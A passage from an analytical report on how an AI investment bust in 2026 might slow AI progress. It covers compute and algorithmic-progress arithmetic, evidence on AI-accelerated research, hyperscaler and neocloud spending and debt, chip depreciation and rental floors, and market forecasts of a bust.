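| 5 | 564 | 188 (10 months behind) | 5.4 (44 months behind) |

The lasting slowdown does less damage than the one-time loss for the first 14 months, but after five years it has done more than four times as much. It would lengthen the recent doubling time of four months to 15 months, or to 11 months if compute grew 1.56-fold a year. If chip research also suffered and computing power per dollar improved by only 25% a year, the doubling time would be 23 months.

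Many busts would fall between these cases. If training budgets halved, stayed flat for two years and then grew again as before, the initial cut would delay progress by about seven months and each flat year by about nine, or roughly two years in total. A bust's length can therefore matter more than its depth, since a brief cut of 90% would delay progress about as much as two and a half years of flat budgets.

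Investment stayed far below its peak for years after both the railway and telecom busts, but Sevilla and Edelman suggest why AI investment might recover faster. Edelman's rule of thumb is that investors will put in about ten times the industry's current revenue each year. If a panic cut that multiple to five, spending would halve once and then grow again with revenue. However, revenue growth doesn't guarantee that investment will recover, since investors shunned British railways even as revenue grew.

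In a later discussion, Nesov estimated that a bust might reduce the compute used for the best models of 2031 by at most a factor of about three. This is close to the one-time case and compatible with the 22-year slowdown in the original post, which assumes that budgets reach a ceiling and stay near it for decades.

The threefold estimate assumes that at least one rich developer survives. Nesov thought such a company would need two to four gigawatts for training by 2030 and as much again for serving customers, and that $40–80 billion of annual revenue could support this. Google had been spending similar amounts on data centers for years. A survivor could also hire people from failed competitors and take over their unfinished sites. The best model might then lose much less compute than the industry as a whole.

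Construction times would soften a bust at first and then slow the recovery. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, building a very large data center or power plant two to three years, and building a new chip factory four to five years. Projects well under way when a crash came would probably still open, as many railways did in 1848. But a developer that wanted to expand again after several years without new construction would face a long wait for more compute.

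These delays also slow the growth in compute that a bust would interrupt. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year of waiting. On a simple extrapolation, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits would push that back to about 2035. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, which shows that a determined company can beat the usual times. Epoch AI also noted that developers could keep scaling up training runs for another year or two by using a larger share of their compute for training.

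AI companies could move a lot of compute from experiments to training. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training the final models took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, with most of the rest going to experiments. On that assumption, training runs could grow tenfold with no new chips, which equals 22 months of growth at the old rate. But OpenAI could do this only once, and it would have to give up almost all its experiments.

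Progress might also continue for a while because research takes time. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if developers stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of improvement in methods would take two or three years to halve. Impressive models released in the year after a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the crash had done no harm.

Bengio and colleagues judge that there will probably be enough chips and power for the largest training runs to keep growing at current rates until 2030, provided investment continues. They also present OECD scenarios in which a large drop in investment is one of several ways AI progress could stall by 2030. The arithmetic above suggests a slowdown rather than a stall, because a flat budget still buys 40% more compute each year. Progress would stall only if something else also went wrong, such as chips or methods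 no longer improving.

### Do better methods need more compute?

Developers that can't afford more chips can still try to use their existing chips better. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that this progress is about threefold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Whitfill and colleagues calculated 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a margin of error from about twofold to 37-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found fourfold to fivefold in two comparisons based on Meta's Llama models, also with wide margins of error.

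If methods improved threefold a year regardless of compute, a bust would slow AI progress much less. Compute and methods together would improve by a factor of 10.7 a year before the bust (3.55 times three) and 4.2 a year after it (1.4 times three). The logarithmic growth rate would fall by about 40%, and a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to 11 or 12 months, compared with 26 months if methods slowed in step with compute.

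Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that much of what people call algorithmic progress depends on compute. An earlier study had estimated that methods for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team tried to account for this gain by training small models and removing the improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the design used in today's language models, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

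Gains were larger in bigger models. The main design for language models before 2017 was the LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. Its successor, the Transformer, processes many words at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a Transformer to reach modest accuracy, and 29 times as much for higher accuracy. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352, before counting other improvements.

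Together they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between making models larger and training them on more data.

A bust would also slow measured algorithmic progress, because part of that progress comes from growth in compute rather than new ideas. When compute grows about fourfold a year, a Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year even if nobody improves the Transformer. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year and the same relationship held, the advantage would grow by about 12%. Researchers who treat this growth as algorithmic progress that will continue regardless of compute are attributing some of the effect of compute to better methods.

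Less compute could also make new methods harder to discover. An idea that only helps large models may look useless in a small experiment, so a developer with little money might drop it. After a bust, though, the leading developers would probably still have at least as much compute as they do now, so they could keep testing ideas at today's scale, but not at the much larger scale they had planned.

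The evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and extrapolated to training runs about a million times larger than the smallest in their fit. They looked only at methods introduced by 2023, before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also considered whether progress might be faster at larger scales, but had too little data to test this.

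### AI that does the research

The strongest reason to doubt these forecasts is that AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a self-reinforcing rise in capability driven by software alone, because it assumes that more researchers, human or AI, would not help without more compute.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their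 main index of test scores was rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

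The headline figure for the speed-up is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much the finding could matter in a bust. If the rate of progress in 2024 and most of 2025 is set at 1, the current rate is 2, with AI contributing 0.8 and everything else 1.2. If the proportional rule holds, flat budgets would cut the contribution from everything else by almost three-quarters, to about 0.3. If AI's contribution stayed at 0.8, progress would continue at about 1.1, slightly above the earlier rate. If AI's contribution fell by the same proportion as the rest, progress would drop to about 0.5.

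METR's evidence can't distinguish between these outcomes, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period. Steady growth made the same kind of difference impossible to see in the experience-curve data. AI may have helped Anthropic use a rapidly growing supply of chips, but it could be much less useful when the supply grows slowly.

In the version of the Whitfill model that includes researchers, if compute growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, effective research labor would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep time horizons on their old trend, instead of the 1.6-fold growth in OpenAI's staff. No company could hire people that quickly, but it could run many more copies of an AI researcher, or better ones. The calculation assumes that extra labor can keep making up for experiments that a company lacks the compute to run, which surely stops being true at some point.

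Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a model in which better AI speeds up research directly. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}$$

where $F$ is capability, $K$ is compute, $x$ is the share of compute used for research, and $\phi(F)$ is how productive research is when AI has reached capability $F$. The square root means that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that research becomes ten times as productive over the period, and that compute doubles every six months. The whole transition then takes 18 months.

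Gan wanted to study international agreements, but the same equation can describe a bust at the start of the transition. The other figures here come from applying the equation to different paths for compute.

| Compute during the transition | Length of the transition |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months |
| One-time threefold loss, then doubles every six months | 25 months |
| Grows 1.4-fold a year | 26 months |
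| Does not grow | 32 months |

A lasting slowdown therefore adds about eight months. Under the proportional rule, the same slowdown would stretch 18 months of progress to more than six years. The one-time loss and the lasting slowdown also have nearly the same effect, because the transition ends before they differ much. But Gan chose the main numbers to match a scenario rather than estimating them from data. If AI made research only slightly more productive, flat budgets would again matter a lot.

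The effect of an investment bust on AI progress also depends on its timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If that is right, developers might get there with chips they already own or have ordered, and a later fall in spending might have little effect. A bust would have more effect if it came before AI could do most of the research.

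Developers' own reports describe only partial automation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise less than the amount of code written or experiments run, because research has many other bottlenecks, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

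OpenAI's follow-up in November reported that its agents performed better on some tasks than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise warn that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and choosing a research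 direction isn't one of them. Choosing well matters more when compute is scarce, because researchers have less of it for experiments that fail.

AI systems that do research also use compute. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI were spending $23,000 a day on coding agents. A bust might make this work cheaper by leaving chips idle, and a developer with money could then run more of these systems than before the crash. A developer that had lost its funding might have to cut both its experiments and its use of these systems.

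## AI spending and hardware markets in 2025 and 2026

An AI bust could mean lower share prices, slower growth in spending or a fall in spending. By early December 2026, AI shares had been falling for two months and lenders had become more selective, but the largest companies were still raising their spending on chips and data centers. Some forecasters expected spending to grow more slowly, but the latest figures showed no fall.

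Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the AI build-out at 3.6% of American GDP, above the peaks of 2.2% for railroads and 1.1% for the internet and telecom. Revenue still trails spending. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return, according to Ma (2026), in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*.

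### Share prices

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell 14% in the month to October 23 (Khanna, 2026, *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*). CoreWeave, the largest listed "neocloud", fell more than 38%. Neoclouds are a newer kind of company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out. The chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., December 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

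Some of the later falls had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's shares dropped 7.8% on December 4, when it delayed its quarterly report because of a board investigation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, told CNBC that people had taken every new sign of weakness over three years as the end of the AI boom, only to see shares reach new highs. A crash in share prices need not stop people from using a technology. According to *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026), shares in the fiber maker Corning fell 92% and shares in the network equipment maker Cisco fell 76% from January 2000 to the end of 2002, but internet traffic kept growing.

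### Borrowing

Lenders' decisions affect construction more directly. Morgan Stanley counted $113 billion of new AI-related debt worldwide in June 2026 but only about $23 billion in September, when AI companies sold no highly rated bonds in the American market. These figures come from *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*, a summary of the bank's research by the Chinese financial journalist 高.

AI companies borrowed 80% less in September 2026 than in June, but June was exceptional, and the drop does not suggest a credit freeze. September's borrowing was still above the 2025 average of $18 billion a month. By the end of September, AI companies had raised $466 billion in 2026, more than twice the $216 billion they borrowed in all of 2025.

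Morgan Stanley described the drop as a pause and gave three reasons: companies had done much of their borrowing early in the year, new data centers were running into trouble over permits and local politics, and a sharp rise in interest rates had forced some projects to renegotiate their terms. The bank expected borrowing to pick up in the last quarter, but it earns fees from arranging such deals, so its optimism deserves some caution.

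Later totals don't show whether it was right, because each counts different kinds of debt. A Federal Reserve measure of debt related to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, and a market estimate for 2026 was $599 billion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Subtracting Morgan Stanley's September total from either figure would not give the amount borrowed since then.

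Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September investors bid eagerly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms but were cautious about AI debt. Oracle, a software company that builds data centers for OpenAI, had particular trouble. *AI債務市場急凍* (吳, 2026) reported that its banks struggled to sell on an $18 billion loan for a project in New Mexico, and that traders quoted the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Buyers worried about construction delays, the site's power supply and Oracle's growing debts. The rating agency S&P had cut Oracle to the lowest investment grade in July.

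### Forecasts and actual spending

In December, Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast of neoclouds' capital spending from 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%, and expected growth in capital spending to slow from about 40% in 2027 to high single digits in 2028.

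They were therefore forecasting slower growth, with spending still rising in both years. The cut to the neocloud forecast averages about $129 billion a year, less than a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought 49% more computing power each year since 2023. If that continued and spending grew by 8% in 2028, companies would add about 60% more computing power in 2028 than in 2027.

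Such forecasts also change quickly. BNEF's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* found that analysts' estimates of 2027 spending by the 14 largest listed data center developers rose 56% between August 2025 and February 2026. The December cuts reverse only part of that increase, and they fall mainly on companies that rely on borrowing.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four hyperscalers together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026, up from the $640 billion or more they planned in January. Microsoft lowered its plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but it blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. The four companies' plans leave about $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, so flat spending that quarter would be consistent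 with those plans and would not be a sign of a bust.

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four companies is likely. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.4 trillion for a group that also includes Oracle and SpaceX, while most analysts expect $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. Spending of $1 trillion would be a record, but the 37% increase from about $730 billion would be roughly half the growth rate of recent years.

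Chip sales show no decline either. Epoch AI's figures show the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing about 2.5-fold a year through mid-2026. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Nvidia's numbers are open to a little doubt because the company delayed its quarterly filing and admitted a serious weakness in its financial controls. It had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

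A bigger problem is that these figures predate the fall in shares. The hyperscalers' third quarter ended on September 30, just before the fall, and they had ordered most of the chips they paid for well before that. British railway shares peaked in 1845 but spending peaked two years later, so strong spending in the autumn of 2026 can't rule out a fall in 2027 or 2028. A few months of market data can show that raising money has become more expensive, and for which companies, but not whether the fall in shares will lead to a fall in construction. The best early evidence of that would probably be canceled chip orders or lower spending plans from the hyperscalers, neither of which had appeared on any scale by early December.

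### Companies with cash and companies with debts

Shares of all four hyperscalers rose on December 7 as investors reacted to the Bloomberg forecast, while shares of CoreWeave, Oracle and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell (Prior, 2026, *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%*). Alphabet can pay for chips out of advertising revenue, but a neocloud often has to borrow before it has signed a customer.

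CoreWeave had $87 billion of liabilities and $4 billion of equity, Thoelcke reports, so a 5% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its shareholders on paper. Some of its bonds yielded more than 15% in October and about 18% by December, when comparable government bonds yielded about 5%. At those rates, a data center would have to be extraordinarily profitable to repay a new loan. CoreWeave instead raised $3 billion by selling shares.

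CoreWeave also signs leases on buildings for 15 years or more but rents the computing capacity to customers for shorter periods. Suppose it leases a building for 15 years and fills it with customers on five-year contracts. If the price of computing has halved when those contracts end, its income falls by half, but it still owes ten years of rent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that signed orders were more than enough to support its debts. Huang said in October that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling, but Nvidia is a shareholder as well as a supplier, and the bond yields have since risen.

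The neoclouds are in trouble despite strong demand. They reported record revenue growth in 2026, and Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). But some of those commitments depend on construction that has hardly begun. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August, out of nearly 500,000 planned, and Anthropic can leave if a large project in West Virginia runs late. SB Energy, which is mostly owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, needs $174 billion to fulfill its contracts and has not yet completed a data center. These projects resemble the British railway lines that Parliament authorized near the end of the 1840s mania, most of which never opened.

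Permits and equipment are also holding back construction. Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large American data center projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. Parekh also cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that only about 35% of the planned pipeline is credible. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, called capital the main bottleneck but also described backlogs for turbines and electrical switches. Some projects in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver.

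The hyperscalers are far safer, but they have used up most of their spare cash. Their free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would add about $270 billion to their costs, more than four times their remaining free cash flow, so they would need much higher profits or much more debt. They could probably borrow the money. Morgan Stanley estimates that the most creditworthy hyperscalers hold cash equal to 132% of their debt, and considers them largely insensitive to interest rates.

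The hyperscalers have also committed to a great deal of future spending. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' combined debts and contractual commitments at just over $4 trillion. These commitments could keep construction going after investors lose confidence, much as calls on railway shares did in the late 1830s. They could also make a later fall more damaging, because a company that can't use the capacity still has to pay for it or negotiate its way out.

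### What the money buys

A data center consists of servers and their chips, the network that connects them, a building with cooling equipment, and a power connection. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The other 35% went on data centers, with expected lives of seven to 40 years. The shorter lives are presumably for equipment such as cooling systems, and the longer ones for the buildings.

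Nebius needs about $250 billion for five planned gigawatts, or $50 billion per gigawatt, according to its chief executive. If that spending were split in Alphabet's proportions, a one-gigawatt site would have roughly $32.5 billion of servers and networking and $17.5 billion of buildings and power equipment. After six years, the servers would be worth nothing in the accounts. If the buildings and power equipment last 20 years on average, they would still be worth $12.3 billion, about a quarter of the original investment.

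Cheaper data centers would leave less behind after a bust. Loizeau (2026) explains in *Building AI data centres at half the cost* that neoclouds build AI data centers for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud facilities, largely because they need much less building. Morgan Stanley also expects AI spending to shift toward chips and other short-lived assets.

### How long chips last

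Alphabet's six-year depreciation period is an accounting estimate, and companies have some freedom in choosing it. Spreading $32.5 billion of equipment over six years gives a cost of $5.4 billion a year. Spreading it over three gives $10.8 billion a year, which lowers reported profits even though the company has paid the same amount of cash. The investor Harris Kupperman first calculated that the AI industry would need $160 billion of revenue a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 spending. He later raised this to at least $320 billion because he decided that data centers would become obsolete faster, according to Transformer.

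Chips can break or become obsolete. Breakdowns reduce a stock of chips gradually. If 5% of chips failed for good each year, 74% would still work after six years, and even at 10% a year more than half would. Failed parts become harder to replace, though, if their manufacturer has moved on to another design.

How quickly AI chips become obsolete depends on how quickly new ones improve. Alderson writes in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that the energy efficiency of AI hardware has been rising by about 40% a year. He argues that this is slower than before and that today's chips will therefore keep their value for longer. Even at that rate, however, new chips would do 5.4 times as much calculation with the same electricity after five years.

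When power is scarce and customers are waiting, an owner has a reason to replace chips that still work. If a site can draw only one gigawatt, each old chip uses power that could run a better one. In a bust, owners would have spare power and little money for new chips, so the same chip might stay in service longer than it would have during the boom.

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of what chips are worth, and they rose in 2026. Epoch AI estimates the rise at roughly 30%, which suggests that owners had little reason to retire older models. People who sell computing, and so are not neutral, disagree about how widespread the increase was. Elon Musk wrote that rents were rising for large networked clusters but falling for smaller ones. Feldman told Prior's interviewers that rents were rising across the market because the memory in new chips had become more expensive.

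If Feldman is right, rising rents are weak evidence of how durable old chips are. A memory shortage makes new chips expensive, which raises the value of old ones. A fall in orders would end the shortage, and rents could then drop even if the old chips worked as well as ever.

### How far rents could fall

Operating cost sets the floor for rents, as Marshall's rule implies. Nesov argues that operating a data center over its whole life adds only 10% to 20% to the cost of building it, so rents could fall to perhaps 20% to 30% of the level that repays construction before owners started switching machines off.

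Estimated operating costs for the one-gigawatt example fall within Nesov's range. A site drawing one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $0.88 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If staff and repairs cost another $0.5 billion a year, or 1% of the construction cost, operating costs total $1.4 billion a year. Over six years, that is about 17% of the $50 billion construction cost.

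The site would also have to earn $10.2 billion a year to repay the servers over six years and everything else over 20, with Gartner's 12% return. The table compares operating cost with the full cost at different electricity prices. The last column leaves out the 12% return.

| Electricity price per kilowatt-hour | Operating cost per year | Full cost per year | Lowest rent, as a share of full cost | Lowest rent if investors need no return |
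|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.9 billion | $11.2 billion | 8% | 13% |
| 10 cents | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | 12% | 18% |
| 20 cents | $2.3 billion | $12.5 billion | 18% | 26% |

The floor is therefore somewhat lower than Nesov's figure unless power is expensive. His own starting point also gives a lower floor, since costs that add 10% to 20% to the price of construction make up only 9% to 17% of the total. But these calculations assume that customers rent every chip all the time. If they rented only half the hours, each rented hour would have to bring in almost twice as much, and at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the floor would be a little under 24%. It would not quite double because idle chips use less electricity. The floor would matter in a glut, when many chips sit idle, so 20% to 30% is a reasonable estimate.

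Rents might not fall that far. Owners might hold back capacity to keep prices up, as Marshall's cloth makers did, and long contracts would protect some of them for years. A company that leases its building also has to pay the landlord, so the lowest rent it can accept for its capacity is higher. If it went bankrupt, though, it could usually get out of the lease, and the landlord might accept a much lower rent from the next tenant.

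The floor also affects how long a chip stays in use in ordinary times. Suppose a dollar buys 40% more computing on new chips each year, and rents fall to match. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an old chip would stop covering its operating cost after a little over six years. If a dollar bought 49% more each year, that would happen after about five and a half years. Alphabet's six-year figure is therefore plausible, and three years looks too short unless electricity is very expensive, chips improve faster or scarce power forces owners to replace old chips early.

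Cheap chip rents would let AI developers that rent by the month train and run their models for a fraction of the old price. Developers that had already bought chips or signed long fixed-price contracts would save nothing. The low rents would not outlast the old chips, because nobody would buy new ones at full price to rent them out at a fifth of their cost.

### The case that AI would leave little behind

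Carlota Perez accepts that bubbles can pay for useful infrastructure, but she considers AI data centers production capacity. In her account, infrastructure gives businesses access to a much larger market, as railways, canals and the postal system did. In an interview with Transformer, she compared AI data centers to "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants". Their products reach customers over the internet, which already exists.

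Under her distinction, the data centers could still be useful after a crash, just as a bankrupt steel plant can still make steel and a hydroelectric dam can outlast several owners. But a second data center does not make the first more valuable in the way that a new railway line did for other lines. The public would get cheap computing for as long as the machines lasted, but not a network that other industries could build on for decades.

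Shane Greenstein's objections are more practical. AI data centers are specialized and often far from users, and their expected lives are short, perhaps three to five years. If companies suddenly stopped training larger models, many of these sites might have no good alternative use. He noted that a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories now houses a data center, but found it much harder to imagine a second use for data centers in the middle of Louisiana.

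The strongest reply is that chips bought to train models can also run them. Distance from users is a smaller obstacle to this reuse than Greenstein suggests. One of Transformer's readers pointed out that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. The trip would therefore add about a tenth to the wait. That delay matters for live translation or conversation, but hardly at all for a coding agent that works for an hour.

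Reuse depends on people wanting more answers from AI. If a bust came because they didn't, running existing models would not put the idle machines to work. More efficient software could also leave machines idle. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI system, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, which would free nine-tenths of the chips unless use grew tenfold. Alderson regards sudden gains in efficiency as the biggest danger to the build-out, because better optical equipment left fiber networks with spare capacity in the 1990s.

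He still expects the industry to absorb any surplus within a few years. In one of his examples, companies build for 50-fold growth in demand over three years and get 30-fold. If demand kept growing at the same rate, it would catch up in about five months. In another, businesses take five years to adopt AI agents when data center owners had planned for two. Chips with six-year lives would then sit idle for half that time. Railway track laid in the 1840s could sit unused at little cost, but chips lose value every year whether or not anyone uses them.

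Buildings and power connections can sit unused for longer than chips can. New sites are hard to connect to the grid, and some American regulators refuse connections to projects that don't bring their own power. In Britain, Nscale's planned data center at Loughton may not get grid electricity until the 2030s. A finished site with a working connection would therefore be valuable to anyone who still wanted to build. The next owner would save a year or more of construction. If costs were split as Alphabet's are, filling the site with new chips would cost about two-thirds as much as starting from nothing.

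The price of such a site would depend on the cause of the bust. If lenders withdrew while demand stayed strong, power would still be scarce and buyers would compete for the best connections. If demand collapsed, many sites would come up for sale at once and few people would need them. Some sites would also need expensive alterations. Alderson notes that Nvidia's B200 chips require liquid cooling, so owners of air-cooled data centers have to refit them to use the chips, and later generations may need something different.

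## Expert judgment on who would own AI after a bust

The price of a half-built data center after a bust would depend on who could still afford to buy it. Forecasters have estimated the chance of an AI bust, but formal forecasts of who would own what afterwards, or of how long a bust would delay AI progress, are very hard to find. Most of the evidence on those questions is opinion from historians, investors and people who work on AI policy.

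### How likely is a bust?

Bank of America surveyed fund managers from November 6 to 12, 2026. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reports that the bank questioned 169 investors who manage $461 billion. A record 38% thought companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected an AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. The share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk rose from 23% in October to 34% (Kommersant, *Bank of America*, 2026). Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020 (HedgeCo Insights, *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006*, 2026).

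The 52% is a share of respondents, not a probability. One company could also announce a cut while total spending kept rising. Microsoft's reduction in October was less than 1% of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. The fund managers weren't preparing for a disaster, since those with more technology shares than their benchmark still outnumbered those with fewer, and only 3% predicted a recession.

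Prediction markets gave lower numbers, partly because some of them define a bust very strictly. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* reproduces the terms of a contract on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The contract pays out if at least three events from a list happen within 90 days. The list includes:

- Nvidia's share price closing 50% below its record
- a large fund of chip shares closing 40% below its record
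- OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy
- another company acquiring OpenAI
- the rent for an H100 chip staying at or below $1 for five days in a row.

On October 10, traders put the odds of this happening by the end of 2026 at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) took this to mean a 94% chance that "the AI trade" would hold through December, but heavy losses could occur without triggering a payout. Chip shares then lost a quarter of their value in October and November, not enough to meet the 40% condition.

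Other sites used looser definitions. The table includes two questions from Manifold, which uses play money (*AI bubble pops in 2026?* and *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*), and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| What had to happen | Date of forecast | Where | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2026, seven big technology stocks fall 20%, or the Nasdaq-100 falls 15% and the press blames an AI bubble | March 2026 | Manifold, about 59 traders | 25% |
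| Before 2028, at least three major news outlets describe a lasting AI downturn as a burst bubble or crash | April 2026 | Manifold, about 33 traders | 39% |
| The same seven stocks "crash" before 2027 | June 2026 | Metaculus | 25% |
| At least three events on the Polymarket list by the end of 2026 | October 2026 | Polymarket | 6% |

A few dozen people betting play money is thin evidence, and all these forecasts predate most of the autumn sell-off.

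Definitions of a crash also go out of date quickly. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which implies a probability of about 17%. Their bet defines a crash as two of three outcomes: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Nvidia's latest figure was about $108 billion, so it could fall by 90% and still be above the threshold.

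Individual forecasters are often bolder. According to Fortune headlines from early 2026, the research firm Capital Economics expected the stock market bubble to burst in 2027, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley expected an AI bust soon. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, an online discussion from before the 2024 American election, one participant gave at least 80% odds that AI investment and AI shares would crash within five years.

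The largest expert panel, a survey of almost 350 experts summarized by Wladawsky-Berger, forecast that private AI investment worldwide would double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Growth at that rate, about 12% a year, would rule out a permanent collapse but not a crash in 2027 followed by a recovery. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later round, which included questions about company valuations and data centers but was meant to find out whether AI-driven research would cause an explosion in capability.

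None of the bust questions asked how much a bust would delay AI.

### Who holds what

A failed AI developer would leave less behind than a failed railway, because the best-known independent developers rent much of their hardware. If OpenAI went bankrupt, most of the chips it uses would stay with the companies that own them, which would need another customer. OpenAI's creditors could sell its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its brand and its customer contracts, but its researchers would be free to leave.

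| | Main holders in late 2026 | What a bust could put up for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Banks, bondholders and private lenders | Loans at a discount, like Oracle's in New Mexico at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar |
| Chips | Google, the other hyperscalers and neoclouds | Chips belonging to neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, with $87 billion of liabilities |
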